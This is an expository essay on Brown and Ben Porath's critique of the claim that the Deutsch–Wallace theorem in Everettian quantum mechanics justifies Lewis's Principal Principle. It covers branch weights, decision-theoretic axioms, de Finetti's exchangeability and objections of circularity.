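# Brown and Ben Porath on the Deutsch–Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle

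## What is the Principal Principle, and why does it matter for many-worlds quantum mechanics?

The Principal Principle is the rule that a rational person who knows the objective probability of an event, and has no inside information about how it turns out, should believe in the event to exactly that degree. The philosopher David Lewis named the rule in 1980. Philosophers have never agreed on why anyone should follow it, even though it sounds obvious when applied to coins and dice.

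An answer may have come, unexpectedly, from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace proved that agents who accept many worlds and obey certain axioms of rational preference must weigh the results by the usual quantum probabilities, a result now called the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. Wallace and the philosopher Simon Saunders hold that the theorem also justifies Lewis's rule. Harvey Brown and Gal Ben Porath dispute this in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020).

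### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state, or wavefunction, which evolves smoothly and deterministically under the Schrödinger equation. The state is often a superposition, a sum of terms that correspond to different values of some quantity. Take a particle whose spin a detector will register as either up or down, in the state

√(1/3) |up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩.

The coefficients are amplitudes (in general they are complex numbers). If the Schrödinger equation also governs the detector, the superposition spreads to it:

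√(1/3) |up⟩ |detector reads up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩ |detector reads down⟩.

This sum doesn't single out one reading, yet experimenters only ever see one. Butterfield (2011) recounts in *Many Worlds?* that by about 1935 physicists had patched this problem by postulating that measurement makes the state jump, or collapse, to a single term. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome equals its squared amplitude, here 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down. The collapse postulate is awkward because "measurement" is a vague word and the jump contradicts the Schrödinger equation.

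Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 to do without the collapse. In Everettian quantum mechanics the wavefunction is real and always evolves deterministically, so both terms survive the measurement. Each term contains a detector, which reads "up" in one and "down" in the other, and an experimenter looking at it. Each term is a branch, a part of the wavefunction that behaves like a separate, nearly classical world. Branches stop interfering with each other through decoherence, a process caused by interaction with the environment. For example, air molecules bounce differently off a pointer at "up" than off a pointer at "down", and the difference soon spreads through the whole room.

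A branch's weight is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In the spin example, the up branch has weight 1/3 and the down branch 2/3. The quantum state fixes these numbers, whatever anyone believes or bets.

### Why call a branch weight a probability?

Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), separates two difficulties, one of which she calls the incoherence problem. An experimenter who knows the state and the Schrödinger equation knows before the measurement that both results will occur. A probability of 1/3 ordinarily concerns something that may or may not happen, and there seems to be no such thing here.

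The other is the quantitative problem. Even if talk of probability makes sense in a branching world, why should the probabilities be 1/3 and 2/3? Both results happen, so one half each looks at least as natural. Branch weights are non-negative and add up to one, as probabilities must, but that isn't enough to make them probabilities. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) points out that the distribution of mass in a body satisfies the same axioms, and nobody takes it for a probability.

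The difference between weighing and counting grows quickly as the spin measurement is repeated. Ten repetitions yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results. Counting assigns 1/1,024 to each sequence. Weighing assigns (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7 per cent, to the sequence of ten downs and (1/3)¹⁰, which is 1,024 times smaller, to the sequence of ten ups. Most sequences contain roughly as many ups as downs, so counting wrongly predicts up about half the time. Laboratories that prepare this state see up about a third of the time.

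Everettians have a better reply than that, because branch counting fails on its own terms. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, points out that thermal fluctuations and scattered light cause branching all the time, so a measurement with two readings has no definite number of branches. Even in a toy model with a definite number, simple counting conflicts with the probability calculus. Suppose only the experimenter in the up branch goes on to measure something else with two possible results. There are now two up branches and one down branch, so the fraction of branches with up has risen from one half to two thirds, although the spin result hasn't changed.

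This rules out a rival but doesn't give a reason to use the weights. Physicists and philosophers have offered several reasons. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) lists derivations of the Born rule from physical symmetries and from an observer's uncertainty about which branch she is in. Deutsch and Wallace start from the preferences of a rational gambler, which connects their argument to Lewis's principle.

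### Credence, chance and Lewis's rule

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, often measurable by the bets the agent would accept. A chance is an objective probability, supposed to hold whatever anyone believes. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), Lewis argued that science needs both. A tritium atom, for instance, has a certain chance of decaying within the year, and people can have credences about what that chance is. Chance also differs from frequency, since a fair coin has some chance of landing heads on all of a hundred tosses.

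The principle connects credence with chance. In symbols,

Cr(E | the chance of E is x, and K) = x.

The left side is a rational agent's credence in the event E, supposing that the chance of E is x and that the further evidence K is true. The right side is x.

The principle restricts what evidence K can include. Lewis imagines an agent who is sure that a coin, due to be tossed at noon, has a 50 per cent chance of heads. She then learns that the same coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. If she remains sure about the chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50 per cent, because the record bears on the next toss only through the chance. But if a reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, her credence should be close to 100 per cent, even though the chance just before noon was still 50 per cent.

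Lewis calls evidence admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only through credence about the outcome's chance. The formula holds for admissible K and fails for the witness's report. Lewis gives no definition beyond this, but he counts facts about history up to the time in question, and facts about how chances depend on history, as generally admissible.

The rule also covers agents who don't know the chance. In Lewis's example, someone has 27 per cent credence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent credence that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent credence that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, weighted by her credence in each, which is 62 per cent.

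If the chance of up in the spin measurement is 1/3, the principle requires a credence of 1/3 in E, where E has to be something like "I shall find myself looking at an up reading". If E were "a detector reads up", an Everettian who knows the state would be certain of it, and 1/3 would be the wrong credence. Lewis noticed that a person can be sure what sort of world he lives in but unsure where in it he is. He set such cases aside as a complication, but for Everettians they are the ordinary case. Brown and Ben Porath add that Lewis did not believe in chances in a deterministic universe, so Everettians need a version of his principle that departs somewhat from his own view of chance.

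### Two links that nobody has justified

In *Many Minds are No Worse than One* (1996), David Papineau asked what it takes to treat a number as an objective probability, and identified two links between probability and practice. The inferential link is that we infer chances from frequencies. An experimenter who sees up in about a third of a long series of trials infers that the chance of up is close to 1/3. The decision-theoretic link is that we base choices on chances. An agent offered bets on up and down with the same prize and the same price should bet on down, because its chance is higher. The Principal Principle is the best-known expression of this second link, and it connects chance to action through credence.

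Papineau argues that neither link has an agreed justification, even in a world without branches. The law of large numbers does not justify the inferential link, though it appears to. It shows that if the chance is p, the frequency will very probably be close to p. That statement itself involves probability, and it goes from chance to frequency, whereas the experimenter needs to infer chance from frequency. The decision-theoretic link is even harder to justify. A gambler wants the prize, and a high chance of it does her no good if it never arrives, so it is unclear why she should choose by chances. Papineau reports that many philosophers have concluded that this is simply a basic fact about rationality.

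He drew a modest conclusion in favour of Everett. Everettians may stipulate that branch weights play both roles, and critics who complain that they have no justification are in the same position. This seems a fair defence, but it shows only that Everettians are no worse off than one-world theorists. Saunders and Wallace want to show that they are better off. Saunders calls the Deutsch–Wallace theorem "little short of a philosophical sensation" because he thinks it shows why credences should follow branch weights, whereas one-world theories can only assume that credences should follow chances.

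How much that would achieve depends on what sort of claim the principle is, and Brown and Ben Porath find little agreement on this. Ned Hall takes it to be true by the meanings of "chance" and "credence". Michael Strevens objects that we cannot just define chance as whatever makes the principle rational, since we would still have to show that the world contains something it is rational to align our beliefs with. Wayne Myrvold thinks the principle concerns beliefs about chances, and would hold even in a world without any.

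### Does carbon-14 have a chance of decaying?

If there are no chances, the principle applies to nothing, and there is no point in trying to justify it. Brown and Ben Porath lean towards this view, and they test it on the case that most favours their opponents.

Carbon-14, the isotope used to date organic remains, has a half-life of 5,700 years, give or take 30. The half-life is the period within which any one nucleus has a probability of one half of decaying. In a large sample, about half the nuclei decay in that time, but this can't be the definition, because a sample with an odd number of nuclei has no exact half. So what looks like an ordinary constant of nature is defined in terms of a probability.

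Donald Gillies, whom Brown and Ben Porath quote, observes that textbooks list decay probabilities alongside atomic weights, and that physicists agree on the values without anyone placing a bet. Tim Maudlin similarly argues that tritium's half-life would be about 4,499 days even if no thinking creature had ever existed. Wallace stresses that people can be wrong about probabilities, for example when they believe that a loaded die is fair. They can also measure a half-life in a laboratory. Both facts are hard to understand if probabilities merely reflect a person's own judgements.

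Brown and Ben Porath examine how physicists arrived at the number. Laboratories have been measuring it since 1946, and physicists now discard the results up to 1961, which ranged from 4,700 to 7,200 years. The current figure is a weighted average of decay frequencies from several laboratories. This resembles measuring a mass, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had emphasised that the uncertainty has a different source. Uncertainty about a mass comes from the imperfect fit between theory and instrument. When the quantity is a chance, the theory itself allows every possible frequency, so even a flawless record of any length could be a fluke. A physicist who calls such a fluke very improbable is using a second probability, which cannot also rest on frequencies without starting an endless regress. This second probability is her credence that the sample is typical, and in that sense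 she is betting.

This shows only that physics needs credences, which Wallace can accept, since he believes in both credences and chances. To support the harder claim that credences are enough, Brown and Ben Porath rely on de Finetti's work on exchangeability.

An agent treats a series of trials as exchangeable if her credence in a sequence of results depends only on how many there are of each kind, and not on their order. For three spin measurements, she gives up-down-down the same credence as down-down-up. De Finetti proved in 1937 that if she holds this attitude to a series that could go on without end, her credence in any particular sequence with k ups in n trials has the form

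∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p),

where p runs from 0 to 1 and μ is a spread of weight over its values. She reasons exactly as if there were an unknown chance p and μ were her opinion about it. Yet the formula follows from her credences about results alone, with no assumption that chances exist.

As results come in, she updates, and μ concentrates around the observed frequency. If one experimenter starts with μ spread evenly, her credence in up on the next trial is one half at first and (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ups in n trials. A colleague's credence starts at 0.8 and moves to (k + 8)/(n + 10). After 300 trials with 100 ups, their credences are 0.334 and 0.348. After 3,000 trials with 1,000 ups, they are 0.333 and 0.335, and an outsider would think that both had measured the same constant.

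Brown and Ben Porath describe the half-life of carbon-14 as "belief highly constrained by empirical facts". They accept as an objective fact that nature contains processes with stable frequencies, but they see no need for a further quantity underlying those frequencies.

This convergence depends on both experimenters treating the trials as exchangeable and on neither ruling out values near 1/3 beforehand. An agent with a badly chosen prior may never learn, whatever the data, and Gillies and Wallace both raise this objection against de Finetti. Brown and Ben Porath call it a serious concern but don't discuss it further. Someone who believes in chances can justify treating decaying nuclei as exchangeable on the grounds that they all have the same chance of decaying. A follower of de Finetti has to take exchangeability as a starting point, which strikes me as the weakest part of the position.

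### The 2020 paper and its thesis

Brown and Ben Porath's paper appeared in *Quantum, Probability, Logic*, a volume on the work of the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, edited by Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker. Pitowsky had come to regard quantum mechanics as a new theory of probability, and probability as a guide to rational expectation, a view Brown and Ben Porath sympathise with. They dedicate the paper to his memory and to Gillies. Gillies taught Brown, and the paper resists his view of radioactive decay.

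A disagreement between Deutsch and Wallace prompted the paper. Deutsch thinks the probabilities in the theorem describe how rational agents decide and have no independent existence in the universe, while Wallace thinks branch weights are objective chances. Brown and Ben Porath side largely with Deutsch. They argue that the theorem does not justify the Principal Principle, because the argument that Wallace and Saunders build on it presupposes the principle and only identifies which number to use as the chance. They also take seriously the objection that the theorem is redundant in practice, since agents who have seen enough measurement results can infer the Born rule from them.

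Whether an Everettian's credences conform to the principle is a separate question from whether the theorem gives her a new reason to accept it. If her credence in the outcome "up" is 1/3, equal to its branch weight, and if "chance" is a name for branch weight, then her credence conforms to the principle, whether she arrived at it by proof, by habit or by watching detectors. Brown and Ben Porath can grant the match between credences and branch weights, and they call it remarkable that rationality and the quantum state might together enforce it. But they deny that the match justifies the principle.

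## How does the Deutsch–Wallace theorem tell an agent to choose when every outcome will occur?

Suppose a bookmaker sells a bet on the spin measurement, with weight 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down. The bet pays 90 on down and nothing on up. In a one-world theory, the buyer gets either 90 or nothing. In Everettian quantum mechanics, she has a successor on each branch, someone with all her memories. The down successor gets 90 and the up successor gets nothing. When she prefers one branching future to another, she is ranking the ways prizes are distributed among her successors. According to the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, a rational agent who knows the quantum state multiplies the value of each successor's prize by the branch weight and adds the results. If she values money linearly, this bet is worth 60 to her.

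### What is there to be uncertain about?

Economists and statisticians designed decision theory for people who don't know what will happen. An Everettian who knows the quantum state already knows what will happen, so it isn't obvious that the theory applies to her.

Saunders argued in 1998 that the agent is still uncertain. In Greaves's retelling, an experimenter called Alice can't sensibly expect oblivion, because having two successors isn't dying. She also can't expect to see both results at once, because nobody ever will. So she should expect to see exactly one, without knowing which. Greaves answers that a person can be uncertain only if there is some fact she doesn't know. Alice will see up because one of her successors does, and she will see down because the other does. Asking which successor she will be wrongly presupposes that she has only one.

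Saunders and Wallace later tried to supply the missing fact. They adapted an idea of Lewis's, which *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) traces to his comparison with overlapping roads. Two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they diverge, and two people may likewise share Alice's body before the measurement. Each can then wonder which of the two she is. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) recounts Tappenden's objection that neither could refer to her own body as opposed to the other's, since they share one body until the measurement. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022) proposes a repair in which several mental states belong to one body. This moves towards the "many minds" theories that Saunders and Wallace hoped to avoid.

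Greaves explains the agent's choice without appealing to uncertainty. People care about their future selves because those selves continue their mental lives, and an Everettian has several such selves to care about. Suppose that if Alice signs a form, her up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither will eat anything. To decide, she has to weigh one successor's interests against the other's. On this account, the numbers in the theorem are a caring measure, which represents how much she cares about each successor rather than how likely each outcome is.

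Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, starts from preferences alone. He asks what sure payment a player would value as much as the bet. He mentions neither uncertainty nor care in his premises, although he remarks that even perfect knowledge wouldn't let a player predict which outcome she will observe.

Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, holds that the Born rule is defensible whether the agent feels uncertain or simply cares about all her successors. The mathematics is the same either way, but the choice affects how plausible the premises look. An agent who expects a single outcome has little reason to care how many branches contain it, but she might well care how many successors she has if she cares about them all.

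### From equal weights to 60

Deutsch begins with the case where up and down each have weight 1/2. The bet again pays 90 on down, and V is its value. The seller loses 90 on down and nothing on up, so the seller's side is worth −V. If the seller also receives 90 whatever happens, the seller ends up with nothing on down and 90 on up, a position worth 90 − V. This is a bet on up with the same prize, and since the amplitudes are equal, Deutsch counts it as the same game as the bet on down. So V = 90 − V, and V is 45.

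The step that counts the two games as the same needs an assumption that Deutsch left tacit. Wallace identified it and named it measurement neutrality: the agent cares about the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs, but not about how the measurement is carried out. Wallace's later proof replaces this with an explicit physical process. Consider two acts, one with a prize on up and the other with a prize on down:

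A: √(1/2) |up⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |no prize⟩

B: √(1/2) |up⟩ |no prize⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |prize⟩

These are different states, because the records of the spin differ. Now let each successor destroy the record and keep whatever she has won. Both acts then lead to

√(1/2) |blank⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/2) |blank′⟩ |no prize⟩.

The successors care about the prize, not the record, so following either act with an erasure doesn't change its value to the agent. With the erasure added, however, both acts produce the same state. If only the resulting state matters, the two erased versions must be worth the same to her, and therefore so must A and B themselves.

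With weights 1/3 and 2/3 this doesn't work directly, because the larger amplitude accompanies the prize in one act and its absence in the other. So Wallace splits the heavier branch. The successor who sees down makes another measurement, with two equally weighted results x and y that don't affect her prize:

√(1/3) |up⟩ |no prize⟩ + √(1/3) |x⟩ |prize⟩ + √(1/3) |y⟩ |prize⟩.

If the agent is indifferent to branching itself, this doesn't change the value of her bet. There are now three branches of equal weight, two of them with a prize, and by the erasure argument it doesn't matter which two.

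The price follows if her utility is linear in money, so that what she would pay for one bet doesn't depend on which others she holds. She values equally three bets that each pay 90 on a different pair of the three branches. If she holds all three, every successor receives 180, so each bet is worth 60. The same method works for any weights that are fractions, and Deutsch handles other weights by bounding them between fractions.

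Wallace doesn't need utility to be linear in money. He measures how much an agent values a sure sum by finding how much weight the best prize must have for her to exchange the sum for a bet on that prize. If her utility grows with the square root of money, she would exchange the bet above for a sure 40. The theorem fixes the weights she must use, but she can be as cautious about money as she likes.

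### Ten axioms

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, sets out ten axioms. Four concern which acts are open to the agent:

- Reward availability: she can always choose an act that gives a particular reward to all her successors.
- Branching availability: she can split her branch into branches with any weights that add up to one.
- Erasure: for any two states with the same reward, there are acts that turn them into one and the same state.
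- Problem continuity: if an act is open to her, so are all acts that differ from it only very slightly.

The other six constrain her preferences:

- Ordering: she ranks the available acts consistently, with ties allowed.
- Diachronic consistency: if her successors on every branch would prefer one continuation to another, so does she.
- Microstate indifference: she doesn't care about microscopic differences within a macroscopic state.
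- Branching indifference: she doesn't care whether a branch splits, provided that nobody's reward changes.
- State supervenience: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- Solution continuity: if she strictly prefers one act to another, tiny changes to either don't reverse this.

Deutsch's explicit premises are fewer and stronger than Wallace's. He assumes that the values of separate payoffs add up, that a buyer's and a seller's positions have opposite values, and that a player can replace part of a game with another of equal value without changing the value of the whole. The first assumption excludes the cautious agent with the square-root utility, unless the payoffs are measured in utility rather than money. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) objected within months, in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, that the proof contained hidden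 probabilistic assumptions. According to Greaves, Wallace's answer is that Deutsch's argument works only in Everettian quantum mechanics, where a measurement is an ordinary physical process. Wallace's longer list of axioms makes such assumptions explicit, but it hasn't ended disputes about the formal details. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) identifies problems in his derivation and suggests corrections.

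### Which axioms rule out counting branches?

Someone who counts branches equally values the original bet at 45, because one branch in two has the prize. Suppose her down successor will then make a further measurement with nine possible results, none of which affects the prize. Nine branches in ten would then have the prize, so she would value the bet at 81 and pay up to 36 to make sure that her successor carries out the measurement. But by branching indifference, the successor doesn't care about the extra measurement, and by diachronic consistency, if none of her successors cares, neither should she. Branch counting therefore violates these two axioms taken together.

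Greaves points out that a branch counter can accept the proof for equal weights and object only when the heavier branch splits. Greaves thinks it begs the question to call the branch counter unreasonable at that point. The real problem with branch counting, which Saunders raised, is that there is no definite number of branches. Wallace uses the same fact to defend branching indifference, since nobody could act on a preference about something so ill-defined and uncontrollable.

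This seems to me a good defence, but it rests on what physics allows an agent to do, and it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks it unreasonable in itself for an agent to be indifferent to how many successors she has. After assessing the earlier proofs, Greaves concluded that Everettians should accept the Born rule as more or less a basic principle of rational action. On that view, the proofs show that the principle is coherent, but a doubter need not adopt it.

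Other rules violate other axioms. David Albert proposed, as a joke, that an agent should multiply each branch's weight by her body mass there, because there is more of her on some branches. She would then want her winning successors to get fatter and her losing ones to get thinner, even if none of them cared about their size, so the rule violates diachronic consistency. Huw Price suggested that an agent treat her successors as a just ruler treats subjects. If this means refusing any act that makes one of them suffer terribly, however small the branch's weight, it violates continuity. Wallace admits that continuity serves mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that the theorem could probably be extended to include them.

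### Does state supervenience smuggle in a probability?

Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, argues that state supervenience is different from physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others, although the two sound alike. Physicalism ties an agent's preferences to the state she is in when she chooses, whereas state supervenience ties them to the states that her acts would produce. Physicalism therefore allows two agents in different states to choose differently, even if the acts available to them would have identical results.

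They might choose differently because they have seen different evidence. Jansson illustrates this with a genuinely random coin. Cyra knows that the coin's set-up fixes its chances, but she doesn't know what those chances are. She prefers a bet on heads if she has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, and a bet on tails if she has seen only 100. The set-up and the bets are the same in both cases, and neither preference is irrational.

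An Everettian called Everley knows that the two results of a measurement, plus and minus, have equal weights. But plus has come up 900 times in 1,000 on her branch, so she sets her credence in plus at 0.9. Lewis's agent could ignore a lopsided record of tosses because she was already sure of the coin's chance. Everley knows only the branch weights, and the theorem is supposed to prove, not assume, that these should guide her credence. Jansson argues that Wallace can't call Everley irrational without a probabilistic assumption, and that if he makes one, his proof no longer derives probability from premises free of it.

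The general point looks right to me, but Everley is a poor example of it. Jansson grants that she cares only about final states, and that erasing a record makes no difference to her. Because the weights are equal, a bet on plus and a bet on minus produce the same final state if each is followed by erasure. Everley chooses between them at one moment, with one record of past results, so no difference in evidence can justify a preference. To keep her 0.9, she has to care about how the final state came about, which is a different objection that Jansson sets aside. The equal-weight step therefore still works with a weaker version of state supervenience, restricted to a single agent in a single state. Wallace's published proof uses the stronger version, which also compares agents in different states.

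Steeger and Read (2026), in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, answer another charge of circularity, about the branches themselves. Decoherence never removes interference completely, so Everettians have to neglect parts of the wavefunction with tiny amplitudes. Critics such as Baker, and Dawid and Thébault, ask what justifies this before small amplitudes have been shown to mean small probabilities. Steeger and Read partly concede the point by assuming from the start that an amplitude close to zero means a chance close to zero, but they assume nothing about the values in between.

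They get the rest from symmetry. Swapping the labels "up" and "down" shouldn't change any chances. If the two weights are equal, the swap leaves the state unchanged, so up and down each have a chance of one half. This argument doesn't need erasure, which Steeger and Read regard as a weak spot in Wallace's proof. Following Mandolesi, they point out that erasure takes two distinct states to a single one. A unitary process, the kind the Schrödinger equation allows, can't do this to two branches at once, so the successors on different branches couldn't both be free to erase at the same moment.

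Steeger and Read propose replacing state supervenience with "state intrinsicity", the axiom that preferences depend only on the resulting state, up to relabellings and similar transformations that leave the rewards unchanged. I think this meets the charge that the proof assumes the whole Born rule in advance. But it gives up Wallace's ambition to assume nothing probabilistic, and it doesn't answer Jansson's objection, because the new axiom includes the old one as a special case. They also accept that their symmetry argument works just as well in a one-world theory, so they doubt that many worlds has the advantage Wallace sees in it.

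### Does it matter what else is measured?

Brown and Ben Porath raise a different doubt about the premises. Two quantities are compatible if a single procedure can measure both. A quantity B can be compatible with both A and C even if A and C are incompatible. For certain particles, for example, one can measure the square of the spin along the vertical axis together with the squares along two horizontal axes at right angles. Rotating the horizontal pair by 45 degrees gives a different measurement, incompatible with the first, but the vertical quantity is the same in both. Non-contextuality requires the outcomes for the vertical quantity to have the same probabilities in both measurements.

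Wallace calls violating non-contextuality obviously irrational, because an agent who did so would prefer an act to the same act under another description. Brown and Ben Porath agree that such a preference would be irrational, but they say this argument covers only a weak form of the condition, which concerns a single procedure. The strong form compares procedures that nobody could carry out together, such as measuring B with A and measuring B with C. These are physically different acts, and Brown and Ben Porath see nothing irrational in giving B's outcomes different probabilities in the two cases. Such probabilities might allow faster-than-light signals, which would be surprising physically but would not make the agent irrational.

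Wallace replies that the strong form follows from his axioms, because processes to which the agent is indifferent can turn either act into the other. If he is right, anyone who shares Brown and Ben Porath's doubt has to reject one of the axioms, most naturally branching indifference or state supervenience.

Brown and Ben Porath find Christopher Timpson's defence the most plausible. It appeals to dynamics instead of rationality. The standard account of how a measurement of B unfolds under the Schrödinger equation gives no reason to think that measuring A or C alongside B would change the probabilities of B's outcomes. They caution that this argument presupposes that the standard account doesn't rely on the Born rule.

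Non-contextuality matters because of a theorem Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. The theorem covers any way of assigning each possible measurement outcome a number from 0 to 1 so that the numbers for each complete measurement add up to one and no outcome's number depends on what else is measured. If the system's state space has at least three dimensions, the numbers must follow the Born rule for some quantum state. The theorem fails in two dimensions, and the spin example used here is two-dimensional. "Up" along a given axis belongs to only one measurement, whose other outcome is "down" along the same axis, so the conditions don't connect the numbers for different axes. Paul Busch proved a similar result for two dimensions in 2003, but he had to assume probabilities for a wider class of measurements.

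The Deutsch–Wallace theorem holds in any number of dimensions, which Brown and Ben Porath count as a significant advantage. It also settles which quantum state to use, a question Gleason's theorem leaves open. An agent who applied the Born rule to a fictitious state would satisfy all of Gleason's conditions. Wallace can exclude her by state supervenience, because two acts may produce the same real state but different fictitious ones.

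## Does the theorem justify the Principal Principle or presuppose it?

Suppose the theorem is sound, so that an agent who knows the quantum state must bet on up and down as if their probabilities were 1/3 and 2/3. Chance doesn't appear in this result. To derive the Principal Principle from it, Wallace needs a claim about what chance is, and Brown and Ben Porath think this claim already contains the principle.

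### Wallace's argument in three steps

Wallace gives his fullest statement of the argument in his 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*. In outline it runs:

1. A rational agent who accepts Everettian quantum mechanics and knows the branch weights has credences equal to them.
2. Chance is whatever fills the chance slot in the Principal Principle. That is, it is the quantity that rational agents must match with their credences when they know its value.
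3. So branch weights are chances, and the principle holds of them.

The first step is the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. The second is a functional definition of chance, which defines chance by what it does, as one might define a heart as whatever pumps an animal's blood. Bacciagaluppi and Ismael, in *Essay Review*, their discussion of the book, point out that Wallace treats worlds the same way, counting parts of the wavefunction as worlds because they behave like worlds.

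As Strevens objected, a functional definition doesn't guarantee that anything satisfies it. The first step is Wallace's answer to him. A one-world theorist can adopt the same definition, but has to assume that some physical quantity satisfies it.

Everettians didn't always think they needed such an argument. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, quotes Saunders's earlier view that no physical theory needs a proof that we may interpret it in a particular way. If objective probability is a theoretical posit like charge or mass, physicists can simply stipulate that branch weights are probabilities. Wallace took Lewis's and Papineau's demand for a link with rational action more seriously. He formulated an "Everettian Principal Principle", but at that stage argued only that it was at least as defensible as the usual one. By 2012 he was arguing that an Everettian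 derivation would solve a philosophical problem that nobody could solve in a world without branches.

### What if the agent doesn't know the state?

Wallace himself thinks the theorem falls short of Lewis's principle. The theorem concerns an agent who knows the quantum state and is sure that Everettian quantum mechanics is true. Lewis's principle also covers people who are unsure of the chances, and real physicists are usually unsure of both the state and the theory. Wallace therefore says the theorem establishes only a "minimal" link between objective probability and action.

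He also sees a gap concerning utility. The theorem derives a scale of value from the agent's bets on measurements of known states, while ordinary decision theory derives one from her bets on matters she is unsure about, such as who won a long-forgotten election. The two scales might disagree. Suppose she would exchange a bet that pays 90 on a branch of weight 2/3 for a sure 40. She also has a credence of 2/3 that a certain candidate won the election, but wouldn't exchange a bet that pays 90 if that candidate won for less than 60. A weight of 2/3 and a credence of 2/3 would then affect her choices differently, so it would be misleading to say that her credence matched the weight.

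Wallace rules this out with his utility equivalence lemma. He uses a thought experiment and some further mathematics to prove that the two scales differ at most in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

His "unified approach" deals with the unknown state and theory. Instead of treating bets and evidence separately, he derives a single set of credences and utilities for an agent who may doubt the theory. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, puts the result as a rule about conditional credence:

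Cr(E | Everettian quantum mechanics is true and the state is ψ) = the weight of E in ψ.

This has the form of Lewis's principle, with a branch weight in place of the chance. Imagine an agent who has 50 per cent credence in Everettian quantum mechanics with a state that gives up a weight of 1/3, and 30 per cent credence in the same theory with a state that gives up a weight of 1/2. Her remaining 20 per cent goes to a one-world theory in which up has a chance of 3/5. Her credence in up should be

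0.5 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 3/5,

or about 44 per cent. The theorem supports the first two terms. For the last she still needs Lewis's principle in its old form, with no proof behind it.

Brown and Ben Porath admire Wallace's rigour here but think a sceptic about chance gains little from it. If the numbers in the theorem are just the agent's personal probabilities, her two scales of utility agree immediately.

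### Brown and Ben Porath's objections

Their main objection is that the second step of the argument uses the principle it is meant to support. Suppose detectives define "the poisoner" as whoever poisoned the soup, and prove that the cook did it. They have discovered something about the cook, but they haven't justified the claim that the poisoner poisoned the soup, which was true by definition. Likewise, Wallace may have discovered which quantity rational credences follow. But if "chance" just means the quantity that rational credences follow, he hasn't shown why credences should follow chance.

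Brown and Ben Porath judge Wallace by his own aim, which was to characterise objective probability without using the Principal Principle and then prove that it satisfies the principle. Saunders comes close to conceding their point when he says that the theorem derives the principle if we identify chances with branch weights, and shows that branch weights are the chances if we assume the principle. Brown and Ben Porath accept only the second description, because the first requires an independent reason to identify chances with weights. Their objection doesn't affect the theorem itself, since its proof doesn't use the definition of chance.

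They also object that the theorem runs in the wrong direction. With Lewis's principle, an agent goes from a known chance to a credence. The theorem starts with an agent's preferences, derives her credences from them, and shows that these equal certain numbers in the quantum state. This objection adds little to the first. The agent in the theorem knows the state, so she knows that up has weight 1/3, and once she has followed the proof she can go straight from the weight to the credence. She doesn't know at the start that the weight is a chance, but the first objection already makes that point.

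A further objection concerns objectivity. In a dialogue in Wallace's book, a sceptic asks whether the decay rate of tritium can really depend on how people bet. Wallace replies that branch weights would be the same if nobody ever bet, but that they count as probabilities because of how they figure in the actions of ideally rational agents. Brown and Ben Porath see a tension between these two claims. They take up Wallace's own comparison of branch weights with physical money. A banknote exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is money only because people treat it as money.

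Accepting the comparison with money means giving up less than they suggest. People could have used shells instead of banknotes, and a note stops being money if everyone refuses it. But if the theorem is right, rational agents couldn't have chosen a number other than the weight, and the weight would be the right number for such agents to use even if there were none. In this respect, being a chance is more like being poisonous. Arsenic was poisonous to humans before there were any humans, in the sense that it would have killed them. Still, this is weaker objectivity than many believers in chance want, and Wallace accepts that chance defined this way differs in kind from charge, mass or length.

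Their last objection is that Everettians say only the wavefunction exists, so a chance that existed independently of agents, over and above the weights, would be an extra ingredient. Saunders doesn't want one, and holds that chance emerges with the branches. Before decoherence, amplitudes can interfere and don't behave like probabilities. *A Challenge for Humean Everettians* (Franklin 2024) gives the example of a particle between a two-slit screen and the detector. Anyone who treated the squared amplitudes there as probabilities would predict the wrong pattern.

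Saunders regards this as an ordinary scientific reduction. Wavelengths of light don't seem to involve colour either, but we can still explain colour with them. Brown and Ben Porath reply that calling the weights objective probabilities is just a manner of speaking. They compare it to telling Laplace, who based probabilities on symmetry, that his credence of one half in heads came from an objective probability inside the coin. Wallace would answer that Laplace's symmetry fails because something must have made the coin land on one side. In Everettian quantum mechanics both results of a measurement occur, so nothing has to break the symmetry. That explains why the weights are a better basis for credence than the shape of a coin, but it doesn't settle whether to call them chances.

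### Can chance be defined without the principle?

Saunders replies more directly to the charge of circularity. He argues that branch weights should be called chances because they also play all the other roles of chance, including its roles in statistics and uncertainty. If those roles are enough to define chance, the theorem can prove the principle without assuming it.

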